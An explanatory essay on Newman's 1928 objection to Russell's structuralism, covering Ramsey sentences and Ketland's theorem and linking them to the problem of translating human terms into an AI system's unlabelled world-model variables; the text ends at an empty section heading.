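# Newman's objection and why structure alone cannot fix the meaning of human terms

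## Structure, Ramsey sentences and the translation of a question

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science that a description of pure structure conveys very little. The British mathematician Max Newman published it in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman answered that such knowledge would amount to little more than knowing how many things the world contains. Philosophers have since used the argument against a wider group of views, which hold that a word such as "electron" gets its meaning from its place in a structure. The argument also bears on a newer problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to connect a question asked in ordinary words with the internal variables that an AI system uses to predict the world.

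### Structure

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure using a group of people and the relation of being acquainted. A map of the group has a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other. One of his groups has four members. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but A and C have never met, and neither have B and D. The map of this group is a ring of four dots.

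The four people are the *domain*, the set of things that a description is about. Logicians treat a *relation* on a domain as the list of cases in which it holds. Acquaintance in this group is therefore the set of pairs (A, B), (B, C), (C, D), (D, A) and their reverses, since acquaintance is mutual. The order within a pair matters for "is the father of", and the list for "lies between" consists of triples. This treatment leaves out everything else about a relation, such as what it is like to know someone, and so it can lose differences in meaning. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, repeat W. V. Quine's example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals but don't mean the same thing.

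A *structure* is the pattern in which relations hold among the things in a domain, whatever the things and the relations are. The exact definition goes by comparison. Take one domain with a relation R and another with a relation S. The two have the same structure if there is a one-to-one pairing f of their members such that

x has R to y if and only if f(x) has S to f(y),

for every x and y in the first domain. Such a pairing is an *isomorphism*. Four towns on a ring road, with "has a direct road to" as the relation, have the same structure as Newman's four acquaintances, though towns and people have little else in common.

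Newman warned that a collection has no structure without a relation, and much of the later argument depends on this point. "The structure of this group" is always short for its structure under some particular relation. The same four people can form a ring under one relation and a chain under another, such as "is taller than" when they line up by height.

An *automorphism* is an isomorphism of a structure with itself, a reshuffling of the members that preserves the pattern. Moving everyone one place round the ring is an automorphism. Swapping only A and B is not, because A knows D and B does not. The ring has eight automorphisms, including the one that moves nobody. So suppose a stranger finds the map without its names and knows exactly who is acquainted with whom. The stranger can write the four names back in 24 ways, of which eight fit the facts and only one is what the mapmaker intended.

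Some structures allow fewer ways to match names to dots. If we add a fifth person, E, who knows only A, then A is the only dot with three lines, E is the only dot with one, and C is the dot across the ring from A. Only B and D can still be swapped. A rich enough pattern can therefore single out its members, provided the stranger already knows that the lines stand for acquaintance.

### Ramsey sentences

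Philosophers of science apply the same idea to whole theories, dividing a theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. An *observational term*, such as "blue" or "colder than", has a meaning they take as already fixed by what people can observe. A *theoretical term*, such as "electron", "gene" or "force", is a term for something unobserved, and the theory is supposed to help fix its meaning.

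The line between observational and theoretical terms is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) reviews the objections. Hilary Putnam pointed out that Isaac Newton's physics applied colour words, which are as observational as any, to invisible particles of light. Grover Maxwell argued that if things seen through instruments don't count as observed, neither does anything people see through their glasses. Rudolf Carnap, who relied on the division, conceded that observability is a matter of degree. David Lewis avoided most of this trouble by defining theoretical terms as those a given theory introduces, and the others as those people understood beforehand. His version is enough to state the problem, which requires only that some words already have meanings and others do not.

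Here is a theory of two sentences. Everyone who drank from the well carries the germ. Everyone who carries the germ gets a fever. "Drank from the well" (W) and "gets a fever" (F) are observational. "Carries the germ" (G) is theoretical: suppose that nobody has seen a germ, and that these two sentences are all anyone can offer by way of explaining the phrase. In logical notation the theory is

∀x (Wx → Gx) and ∀x (Gx → Fx).

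Write the whole of it as Theory(O, T), where O stands for the observational terms W and F, and T for the theoretical term G. Next, strike out G wherever it occurs and put a variable, X, in its place. The result, Theory(O, X), is not yet a claim about anything, because X does not name a property. It becomes one with the addition of a prefix, "there is an X such that Theory(O, X)":

∃X [∀x (Wx → Xx) and ∀x (Xx → Fx)].

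The theory's *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is "There is some property that everyone who drank from the well has, and everyone who has it gets a fever."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same consequences in observational vocabulary. Here, both imply that everyone who drank from the well gets a fever. The Ramsey sentence doesn't eliminate the unobserved, since it still requires some property to play the germ's part, but it no longer specifies which property. X could be carrying the germ, having swallowed a poison in the water, or belonging to any group, however arbitrary, that includes every drinker and excludes everyone without a fever. If the drinkers swallowed a poison and carry no germ, the original theory is false, but the Ramsey sentence may still be true.

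Ramsey (1929), in *Theories*, worked through an example to see whether a theory's terms should be defined explicitly. A person sees blue, red or nothing, feels their eyes open and shut, and steps forward and back. The theory accounts for these experiences with three places arranged in a circle. The first is always blue, the second alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour by no known law. Ramsey concluded that in a finite case like this, one can always define the places and their colours in terms of the experiences, but the definitions are complicated and arbitrary. They must stipulate what colour the third place has when nobody is looking, for instance red unless someone observes it to be blue. If the person later discovers a law for the third place, the definition has to change, and with it the meaning of the whole theory. Ramsey therefore left the terms as variables.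 He compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time". A reader can reason about the characters without knowing who they are, so long as every sentence belongs to the same story.

### Why structure seemed to be enough

There were good reasons to hope that structure might suffice, one being that structure can be described clearly. Russell (1919) observed in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* that a geometer need not care what points are, since anything that satisfies the axioms will serve. He thought physics was in much the same position, with laws like sentences in a language whose grammar we know but whose vocabulary we do not. *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) extended this view to all knowledge of the external world. Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes, so if notes of different pitch form a series, their causes form a corresponding series, whatever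 those causes are in themselves. Logic can express this correspondence without appeal to anyone's private sense of what sound is like.

Privacy mattered even more to Carnap. He argued in 1928 that because each person's stream of experience is different, science must consist of statements about form if everyone is to share it. Two people cannot compare their sensations of green, but they can agree that one shade is darker than another and that the relation "darker than" is transitive. Demopoulos and Friedman compare the two programmes in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Russell was prepared to turn theoretical terms into variables, whereas Carnap proposed doing so with every nonlogical term, including observational ones.

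The motive most often cited today comes from the history of science. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel derived equations for the behaviour of light from the assumption that light is a vibration in an ether. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory replaced his, and physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations survived. Henri Poincaré, and much later John Worrall, concluded that Fresnel had been wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. That would explain why discarded theories so often predicted well. The case favours this view, but Frigg and Votsis report that several critics consider it atypical, and that Worrall accepts the point. More often an old equation reappears only as a limiting case of a new one, as Newton's law of motion does in general relativity, and whether "the same structure" has survived is then a matter of judgement.

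These arguments are about what knowledge people can infer, pass on to one another, or expect to keep, not about what words mean. But if all that anyone knows about electric charge is the part it plays in a pattern, it is natural to suppose that "charge" means whatever plays that part. Demopoulos and Friedman read Russell's thesis in this way, as the claim that we can explain what theoretical terms refer to through what observational terms refer to, without defining the theoretical terms in observational ones.

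### A question in one vocabulary, a model in another

The same step is attractive when the pattern is inside a machine. A *world model* is the set of internal variables an AI uses to represent and predict the world. Suppose a person asks such a system whether the kitchen is on fire. The system has learned to predict what its cameras will record, using variables of its own. Nobody labelled these variables, and they may not include one for fire. To get an answer, someone needs a *translation map*, a rule that assigns to each human term a variable, or a function of variables, in the AI's world model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has described learning such a map as the core difficulty in getting an AI to report what it knows.

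Good predictions do not determine how a person's terms map onto an AI's variables. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about everything they both observe but can explain those observations with completely different hidden variables. Likewise, an AI could make all the same forecasts as a person about the camera images and still have no single variable that corresponds to the person's word "fire".

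The person and the AI are modelling the same world. If both models are accurate, each resembles that world in structure, so they should resemble each other. This suggests choosing the map between them that best preserves structure, a rule that de Blanc (2011) adopted explicitly in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considered an agent whose programmers stated its goal in terms of one model, and which then comes to believe a new one. For example, a machine built to regulate the motion of atoms might learn quantum mechanics. He wanted a function φ from the states of the new model to those of the old, so that the agent could value each new state according to the old state it corresponds to. He required that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how the states are labelled. If the two models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are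 nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

His test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model simulate the other by translating a state across, predicting the result of a step there, and translating the result back with as little error as possible. The search stopped at several different solutions. The best of ten runs paired each end with the corresponding end and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner ones. Under this translation, the agent's goal became standing at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would have wanted.

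The method is appealing because nobody had to tell the agent which new cell was "the right-hand end", and a computer could do the matching. For a large AI system with many thousands of unlabelled variables, a method that needs no labels may look like the only practical one. There is also evidence that suitable patterns exist. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes language models whose internal activity, when a prompt mentions a historical event, falls along a line in roughly the order of the dates. He also warns that such correspondences are easy to find, and that finding one is not enough to establish what the activity represents.

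The match in the corridor example also relied on more than structure. De Blanc kept the agent's two actions and three visual signals the same in both models, so "step left" and "sees the right end" had fixed meanings before the matching began, much as observational terms do in a Ramsey sentence. Without that restriction, a mirror-image map that pairs the left end of one model with the right end of the other, and swaps the two actions and the two end signals, would match equally well. A rule based only on structure could not choose between the two maps, and the agent might go to the wrong end.

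In a corridor, fixed actions and signals are enough to determine the correct translation. But people mostly ask about things further from the sensors, where the rule requires only that some variables, under some relations, form the right pattern. How many different maps would meet that requirement, and what would make one of them the correct translation?

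## Newman's argument against Russell

Newman examined one chapter of *The Analysis of Matter*, in which Russell set out his causal theory of perception. He found that the number of relations that fit a given pattern depends on little more than the number of things there are to relate.

### The thesis of 1927

Russell started from the fact that people looking at the same table from different sides see it differently, and that the differences roughly follow the laws of perspective. He called each of these experiences a *percept*. One can arrange the percepts in a space around a common centre, where common sense puts the table. The observers occupy only a few positions in this space, and Russell assumed that events nobody perceives continue the pattern and obey the same laws. Newman compared this to finding a large white screen on which a red pattern emerges wherever someone treats a small patch.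 If every treated patch looks like part of a set of concentric circles, it is reasonable to infer that the circles run across the whole screen.

Russell thought people could know a good deal about these unperceived events, but "it is only structure that we can validly infer". He recommended complete agnosticism about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. People know what red looks like, but all they know about the outside event that causes them to see red is its place in a series. As Demopoulos and Friedman put it, Russell allowed people to know properties of the relations among external events, but not the relations themselves. They might know, for example, that a certain relation is transitive without knowing which relation it is.

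Newman found Russell's view attractive, and he agreed that some of the main questions about matter are structural. To say that matter consists of atoms, he suggested, is like saying that the London Underground consists of stations. The best way to describe the whole system is to give the plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a single dot. Whether matter has this kind of structure is a real question that people have to settle by evidence. Newman objected that Russell's thesis, taken strictly, leaves no such question to settle.

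### The argument

1. According to Russell, people know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure.
2. A collection of things has a structure only under some particular relation.
3. If people knew which relation this was, they would know something about the unperceived world besides its structure. The thesis therefore leaves them with a statement of the form "there is some relation R under which the unperceived events have structure W".
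4. Take any collection of things, and any structure with the same number of members. Some relation among those things has that structure.
5. The statement in step 3 is therefore true of every collection with the right number of members, and conveys nothing about the collection except that number.

Step 4 has a short proof. Draw W as a map, and let S be the relation that its lines show. Take any domain with as many members as there are dots. "As many" means that some one-to-one pairing matches each dot with a member of the domain. Now define a relation R on the domain by copying the lines across:

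x has R to y if and only if the dot paired with x has S to the dot paired with y.

We defined R to make the pairing an isomorphism, so the domain has structure W under R. The same method works for relations among three or more things, for several relations at once, and for infinite domains. The proof does not depend on what the members of the domain are or how they are in fact connected.

Four stones in a bag, for instance, can be given the same structure as the ring of four acquaintances. We pair each stone with one of the people and count two stones as related if their partners know each other. This relation is not an interesting fact about the stones, but it qualifies under Russell's own definition, which counts any set of pairs that satisfies some condition as a relation.

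Newman's example has four objects, a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between a and each of the other three, but between no other pair. Its map is a star, with a in the centre and a line from it to each of the others. The condition "x is a, and y is α or β or γ" defines the relation, and one can write a similar condition for any four objects.

### How many relations fit

For a finite domain, we can count the relations that have a given structure. If the domain has n members, then

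n! = (number of relations on the domain with the structure) × (number of automorphisms of the structure).

The number of ways to pair n dots with n things is n!, which for four things is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Each pairing yields a relation when we copy the lines between the dots onto the things, and every relation with the structure comes from at least one pairing. Two pairings yield the same relation exactly when they differ by an automorphism, so each relation comes from as many pairings as there are automorphisms.

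The star has six automorphisms, since its three outer dots can change places in six ways while the centre stays put. That leaves 24 ÷ 6 = 4 relations, one for each choice of centre. The ring has eight automorphisms, which leaves 24 ÷ 8 = 3 relations. A direct count confirms this. Each person in a ring of four is a stranger to exactly one other, so choosing a ring means splitting the four people into two pairs of strangers, and there are three ways to do that.

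| Structure | Pairings (n!) | Relations with the structure | Automorphisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star of four | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Ring of four | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Four people in order of height | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Ring of four, plus a fifth person who knows one of them | 120 | 60 | 2 |

The two factors correspond to two things a person may not know: which relation is meant, and which object plays which role even when the relation is known. The stranger with the nameless map of the ring could narrow the 24 ways of filling in the names to eight only by knowing who was acquainted with whom. A stranger who did not know what the lines stood for would have had no reason to reject any of the 24.

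For a fixed number of things, reducing our ignorance about which thing plays which role increases our ignorance about which relation has the structure by the same factor. An order of four people by height has no symmetry, so knowing that the relation is "is taller than" settles everyone's place, but 24 different relations on those four people have that structure. Adding detail to a theory of physics likewise helps to settle which object plays which role under relations that people already know. It also increases the number of unknown relations that fit the theory, so it cannot single out one set of relations.

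### "Real" and "important" relations

Newman thought that the only way to resist the argument was to deny step 4, by narrowing what counts as a relation. A defender of Russell might say that relations made by listing pairs are "fictitious", while the relation that organises the world is "real". Newman called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. An example is the relation defined by the condition "x is a, and y is α or β or γ". The defender could then reply that there may not always be a *real* relation with the required structure.

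Newman granted part of this. If people knew only that some objects existed, he did not think anyone could prove that real relations of every structure held among them. It would be hard even to name such objects, since nobody could explain which one "this" referred to. But Russell claimed to know at least one structure of the unperceived events. The map of that structure consists of things people can identify, such as dots on paper, and each event can take the name of its dot. Suppose that four events are named a, α, β and γ in this way. The star can then be described as the relation of being "denoted by letters of different alphabets", which links a to each event with a Greek letter but links no two events with Greek letters to each other. This relation is trivial, but it is not fictitious, and describing it does not require a list. Demopoulos and Friedman show that the same method works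 for any relation specified by a list. We can find a real relation with the same structure among other objects, such as names, pair those objects with the original ones, and then relate the original objects whenever their partners are related.

The reply is ingenious, but an opponent need not accept it. Giving each event a letter is itself a way of listing the events, and if the known structure has automorphisms, the map alone does not determine which event gets which letter. The opponent could insist that a real relation must hold whatever anyone calls the things it relates. That is a stronger demand than the one Newman was answering, and the opponent would have to explain what it means. Newman expected that attempts to exclude unwanted relations kind by kind would fail, and that the defence would end up depending on a distinction between "important" and "trivial" relations.

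Russell had already used the word "important" in discussing geometry. The axioms of a geometry may hold of places in physical space, but they also hold if we take each point to be a set of numbers, its coordinates. Russell called the physical interpretation the important one. Newman accepted this because only the physical interpretation involves percepts. That test selects a domain, as Demopoulos and Friedman point out, whereas Newman's problem arises after the domain has been settled. The domain then consists of the unperceived events, and the choice is among relations on them. All that anyone knows about these relations is the pattern in which they hold, which is the same for all of them. Importance would therefore have to be a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Carnap accepted something close to this in the same year, when he took "founded" relations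 as basic.

Newman also said that a useful classification of relations must apply to relations among unperceived events, and that logic alone must not guarantee that the favoured class contains a relation for every structure. Even then, defenders of the classification would need evidence that some structures are missing from the class. Otherwise "some favoured relation has structure W" might be true for every W, and would again exclude nothing. Newman expected that no structures would be missing, judging by collections of familiar objects.

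Champagne (2012), in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, proposes to replace importance with history. Observers gather their data in a certain order, and the structure they build first has a connection with the world that later reshufflings of it lack. Similarly, an athlete who matches a record throw to the centimetre has not set the record. This is a good reason to prefer an original theory to a copy derived from it, but it is less help against Newman, because his rival relations are not copies of a theory. Four star-shaped relations hold among any four objects before anyone theorises about them, and none comes first. If the original theory is only that some relation has structure W, its age does not determine which relation that is.

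### A relation known directly

Newman concluded that Russell had to give up the strict form of the thesis, because people must understand at least one relation directly to know anything about the unperceived world beyond its existence. He suggested *causal proximity*, which holds between two events if they happen near each other in space and time, overlap, or something similar. Knowledge of unperceived events would then be knowledge of their structure under this relation.

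A name for the relation is not enough. Newman took Russell's own candidate to be "causal continuity", but if that phrase means only "whichever relation gives the world structure W", then the statement is as empty as before. People have to grasp what it is for two events to be adjacent when nobody perceives either of them. (Later causal theories of reference ask for less, since on those theories a causal link can fix what a word refers to even if speakers do not understand the link.)

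Newman saw drawbacks in this repair. People learn what proximity is from pairs of percepts, and they would have to stretch the concept to apply it inside an atom, where its meaning is open to doubt. Phenomenalism, a rival view, avoids this difficulty. Phenomenalists, as Newman used the term, believe in other people's experiences but not in events that nobody perceives, so they talk only about kinds of things everyone is acquainted with. An idealist could also ask why, if Russell allows that people know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world directly, they could not know others.

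Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, which Grattan-Guinness (2012) transcribes with the rest of the exchange in *Logic, Topology and Physics*. Russell wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He added that he had not really intended to say that nothing but structure is known. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space-time and, in particular, that they could stand in the relation of *co-punctuality*, which holds among five events when there is a region common to all of them. Co-punctuality can hold among percepts, and Russell thought people could perceive it. He had not yet had time to work out how far this one relation would protect him from Newman's objection, or how much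 it would weaken the rest of his metaphysics.

Co-punctuality is a relation much like causal proximity, so Russell was adopting the repair that Newman had described. By then Newman had doubts about it. He replied on 29 May that the problem was "essentially one of *meaning*", and that he was not sure causal proximity between unperceived events had a definite meaning. He trusted succession more, because he believed he understood directly what it is for unperceived things to happen one after another, whereas the idea of spatial separation comes from qualities of percepts. He said he did not know whether succession was enough "to make a world".

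### A missing "not"

In his letter, Russell agreed that a purely structural statement asserts only how many things there are, but he added that this is not quite so trivial as it seems if, "as is not improbable", the number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text is missing a "not" and Russell meant "not finite".

His case depends on the idea of a *well-ordering*, an arrangement in a line such that every group of members has a first member. Any two well-orderings of the same finite number of things have the same structure, but infinitely many things can be well-ordered in ways that differ in structure. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered, and they remain so if we move 1 to the end, after all the others, but only the second arrangement has a last member. Russell's construction of points in space-time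 assumed that events could be well-ordered, and Landini argues that it also assumed infinitely many of them. On this interpretation, Russell thought that Newman's objection would succeed only in a finite world, and that his own theory had already avoided it.

Landini reports that the typed original shows no sign of a missing word, although Russell had gone over it and corrected the spelling elsewhere. He replies that the sentence can carry the negative sense without the word. But the sentence also makes sense as it stands, because the claim that there are exactly a certain number of events is definite and could be false.

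Whether Russell meant "not finite" matters less to Newman's argument than to Russell's biography. In an infinite world, the number of events doesn't determine what structure a *particular* well-ordering has, but it still guarantees that every structure of that size belongs to some relation, because the copying proof also works for infinite domains.

### Did Russell hold the thesis?

Russell never published a reply, and historians disagree about why. Grattan-Guinness thinks Russell forgot about the objection, since in 1944 he professed surprise that anyone could question the causal theory of perception. Pashby, in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, suggests that Russell had little to retract, because Newman had found an ambiguity in the wording that could be removed using a view already in *The Analysis of Matter*, that people perceive some relations.

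Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, trace this view back to 1912, when Russell held that people are acquainted with relations of space and time, and that such relations also hold among physical objects they are not acquainted with. Elkind and Shipley distinguish inferring the structure of a relation we already know from inferring that some unknown relation exists and has a given structure. Newman's objection applies only to inferring an unknown relation, and they believe Russell was inferring the structure of a known one.

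A passage in *The Analysis of Matter* poses a difficulty for Elkind and Shipley. Russell says that the spatial relations people perceive are "not identical" with those that physics assumes among objects, and only correspond to them. Elkind and Shipley take him to mean that the instances differ while the relation is of the same type. Landini reads the passage literally. In his view, Russell had always assumed that unperceived events cause percepts in a regular way, so that different percepts must have different causes. Landini argues that this knowledge of how events are linked to percepts leaves Russell's structural thesis intact.

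If Landini is right about what Russell meant, Russell's answer to Newman was weaker than Landini supposes. A relation that merely corresponds to a perceived one is still unknown, and all anyone can say is that some relation among the unperceived events has the right structure. The causal link limits where events that produce percepts can stand in the pattern, but an event that never produces one could stand anywhere. On Elkind and Shipley's reading, Russell has a real answer to Newman, but only because he does not believe that people know only structure.

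In *Human Knowledge* (1948) Russell took this position openly, though he did not mention Newman. He wrote that the relation that orders space-time must be one "defined in terms derived from experience"; only then does a statement about the geometry of space-time have substantial empirical content. Demopoulos and Friedman, who revived Newman's argument in the 1980s, found Russell equivocal on the point for the rest of his career, but the 1948 passage seems clear.

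Between the two dates, in 1940, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used the objection against the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who also held that physics is knowledge of structure. Braithwaite thought Newman had shown that "structure depends upon content". Eddington replied, but Solomon (1989), who describes the exchange in *An Addendum to Demopoulos and Friedman (1985)*, says he misunderstood how general the argument was.

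### "Some relation" and "this relation"

Much of the disagreement about Russell concerns what it means to know a structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman's objection. On the first, Russell replaces every non-logical term of a theory with a variable and asserts that something satisfies the result, which amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, people know the structure of the relations among external objects but not the identity of the objects. Lutz considers such knowledge far from trivial, and on this reading Newman's supposed objection merely expresses what a structural realist believes.

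In the example of the four acquaintances, suppose we know only that there are four people. If we then learn that some relation among them forms a ring, we have gained no information, since step 4 guarantees it. But learning that *acquaintance* among them forms a ring rules out most of the possibilities. Four people make six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Only three of these are rings, so we can rule out the other 61, even though we still don't know who is next to whom.

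Newman's objection needs the "some relation" reading. Elkind and Shipley quote a formula by the philosopher Christopher Pincock that makes the difference plain. Let S stand for all the formal properties that make up the structure, such as being transitive. The statement that Newman attacked is

there is some relation R such that R has S and R holds among the external events.

In the version that escapes him, a particular relation C, which people know from experience, takes the place of the variable:

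C has S and C holds among the external events.

The copying proof produces some relation with structure S but cannot guarantee that C is that relation. The change helps only if "C" already has a meaning when it applies to external events. We can learn what acquaintance is by watching people meet, but we cannot learn in this way what a relation is if it holds only among events nobody perceives. Describing its structure in more detail will not identify it either.

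## Fixing the observational terms: what the Ramsey sentence still says

Newman's proof applies to a statement in which every relation has become "some relation". In a Ramsey sentence, only the theoretical terms become variables, and the observational terms stay as they are. The resulting claim is that the unobserved world has a pattern that connects in a stated way with what people observe.

This restores some content. The Ramsey sentence about the well, for example, is false if a single person drinks from it and stays healthy. It is less clear whether fixed observational terms limit anything nobody observes, because a variable can be easy to satisfy even when everything around it is fixed. Ketland (2009), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, takes the true sentence "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John". If we keep both names and replace only "is the grandfather of",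 the result is "Max Born has some relation to Olivia Newton-John", which would be true of any two people.

In 1985 Demopoulos and Friedman argued that whole theories fare little better. Suppose that a theory is consistent and that all its purely observational consequences are true. Then, they claimed, set theory alone guarantees that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided there are enough things in the domain. Someone who asserts the Ramsey sentence would be asserting that the theory's predictions are correct and the world is large enough, and nothing else. Russell's realism about matter would turn back into the phenomenalism he had abandoned, and all theories with the same observational consequences would be equally true. (Hilary Putnam used nearly the same construction against a broader kind of realism.)

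### Two events and three unobserved things

Suppose a detector registers two events. Event a produces a click and event b does not. There are also three things that nobody observes, p, q and r. The theory is a single sentence: an event clicks if and only if it is joined to a charged thing. "Clicks" is observational and "charged" is theoretical. "Joined to" is a *mixed predicate*, a predicate for a relation between observed and unobserved things. If we replace both "charged" and "joined to" with variables, the Ramsey sentence is

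there are a property X and a relation Y such that, for each event e, e clicks if and only if e has Y to something that has X.

To make this true, let p be the only thing that has X, and let Y hold only between a and p. Then a stands in Y to something that has X, and b does not. We did not need to know anything about p, q and r except that at least one of them exists.

Now suppose r is in fact the only charged thing, and b is the only event joined to it. The original theory is false, because b should have clicked and a should not have. But its Ramsey sentence is still true, since X does not have to be charge. The opposite theory, that an event clicks if and only if it is *not* joined to a charged thing, also has a true Ramsey sentence, because we can let Y hold between b and p instead. So the Ramsey sentences are compatible even though the theories contradict each other. Jane English proved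 in 1973 that Ramsey sentences of empirically adequate theories cannot contradict one another.

There are 8 ways to choose which of the three things have X and 64 ways to choose which of the six pairs of an event and a thing stand in Y, which makes 512 combinations. Of these, 91 satisfy the theory: 48 in which exactly one thing has X, 36 in which two do, and 7 in which all three do. The first Ramsey sentence is true as long as there is at least one such combination. In 47 of the 91, p has X, and in the other 44 it does not. The same counts hold for q and r. Knowing that the Ramsey sentence is true therefore barely helps us work out which of the three things the theory calls charged.

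The Ramsey sentence can still be false. If we add to the theory that every event is joined to a charged thing, it follows that every event clicks. But b does not click, so the Ramsey sentence is false whatever X and Y are. If we add instead that at least four things are charged, the predictions about a and b are as accurate as before, but the Ramsey sentence is false because there are only three things that could have X.

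A requirement about how many things exist can look like a detailed description of structure. Suppose we add to the theory that something is charged, that for every charged thing there is a heavier charged thing, that nothing is heavier than itself, and that if one thing is heavier than a second and the second is heavier than a third, the first is heavier than the third. Once "charged" and "heavier" become variables, every infinite collection satisfies this description and no finite collection does. Ketland gives a similar example, the theory that moments of time are ordered like the real numbers. Once "moment" and "before" become variables, the theory requires only that the world contain at least as many things as there are real numbers.

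### Ketland's theorem

Demopoulos and Friedman gave their argument in a few lines. Ketland set out to prove it in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004) and found that it needed a correction. He divides the world into observable and unobservable things. Observational relations hold among observable things, theoretical relations among unobservable things, and mixed relations between the two. In the Ramsey sentence, variables replace both the theoretical and the mixed predicates.

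A *model* of a theory is a domain, together with relations on it, in which every sentence of the theory is true. Its members can be numbers or anything else. The model is *full* if the variables for relations range over every set of pairs, triples and so on of the appropriate kind. It is *empirically correct* if its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the world. Ketland's theorem is:

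A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and contains as many unobservable things as the world does.

One direction is immediate. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations among the real things satisfy the theory, and the real things together with those relations are a model of the required kind.

For the other direction, suppose that we have such a model, made of numbers, say. We need two pairings.

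1. The pairing φ matches the model's observable members with the real observable things. Because the model is empirically correct, we can choose φ so that it preserves every observational relation.
2. The pairing ψ matches the model's unobservable members with the real unobservable things. Some such pairing exists because there are equally many of each, and any one will do.
3. We now copy the model's other relations onto the real things. In the detector example, φ(x) has Y to ψ(y) if and only if x is joined to y in the model, and ψ(y) has X if and only if y is charged in the model.
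4. Together, φ and ψ are an isomorphism between the model and the real things under the copied relations. The theory is true in the model, so it is true of the real things under those relations, and the Ramsey sentence is true.

Observation constrains φ, which must pair the clicking event in the model with a. Only the number of things constrains ψ, so any of the six ways of pairing three numbers with p, q and r works. The proof applies Newman's copying argument to only the unobservable part of the world.

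The theorem may not even settle how many unobservable things there are. Frigg and Votsis point out that most theories have models of different sizes, so the truth of the Ramsey sentence implies only that the unobservable world is as large as one of those models. The detector theory, for example, has suitable models with one unobservable thing and with a million.

Ketland directs this result at structural realists, who believe that science reveals the structure of the unobservable world but not its nature. Some of them, including John Worrall and Elie Zahar, hold that a theory's Ramsey sentence expresses everything people can know from the theory. They intend this as a middle position between full realism and Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, which holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it fits everything observable. The theorem implies that the only thing the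 middle position adds to van Fraassen's is a claim about how many unobservable things there are.

Steven French and James Ladyman have suggested that the problem arises from treating theories as sentences, and would disappear if we treated them as families of mathematical models. Peter Ainsworth, who surveyed the replies to Newman in 2009, showed that the problem remains. Frigg and Votsis report his proof that claiming one of the models has the structure of the world is equivalent to asserting the Ramsey sentence. A model made of numbers can match the unobservable world only under some relations among unobservable things, and unless someone specifies those relations, we can use the copying argument to supply them.

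### Why correct predictions are not quite enough

Demopoulos and Friedman required that a theory's purely observational consequences be true. Ketland calls a theory that meets this condition *weakly empirically adequate*. He calls a theory *empirically adequate* if it has a full model that is empirically correct. Every empirically adequate theory is also weakly adequate, because whatever follows from a theory is true in all its models, including the empirically correct one. The converse can fail if there are infinitely many observable things.

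The simplest counterexample comes from the logician Johan van Benthem, and it is easy to adapt to the detector. Suppose that the detector clicks forever. There is a first click, and after every click there is a next one. Call a click "marked" if it is joined to a charged thing. The theory now has three claims:

- Some click is marked.
- The first click is not marked.
- If a click is not marked, the next one is not marked either.

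Every real click comes finitely many steps after the first, so the second and third claims imply that no real click is marked. This contradicts the first claim. No choice of relations can therefore make all three claims true of the real clicks, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

Yet the theory is consistent and has no false observational consequences. This can be shown with a longer series, in which infinitely many further clicks come after all the ordinary ones. The further clicks are ordered like the integers, so none of them is the earliest. If we mark all the further clicks and none of the ordinary ones, all three claims are true. In Ketland's framework, observational sentences can generalise about clicks and their order but not about sets of clicks, so they cannot express "finitely many steps after the first". As a result, exactly the same observational sentences are true of both series.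 Anything observational that follows from the theory is true of the longer series, and therefore of the real one. But the two series are not isomorphic, and no model of the theory has an observable part that matches the real one.

If the whole domain is finite, the original claim is correct, as Ketland later showed for a single-domain version of the framework. One sentence can then state exactly how many things there are and which observational relations hold among them. A theory with no model fitting this description would imply that the description is false, and so would have a false observational consequence.

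Frigg and Votsis consider the gap serious because most theories that involve numbers have infinite models. They also warn that informal accounts of the theorem often repeat the uncorrected version. Demopoulos accepted the correction in 2008 and said that he and Friedman had meant the stronger notion. Their conclusion holds under that notion. Beyond correct predictions, Ketland's condition requires a closer fit with *observable* things, but nothing more of p, q and r.

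### Zahar and Worrall's reply

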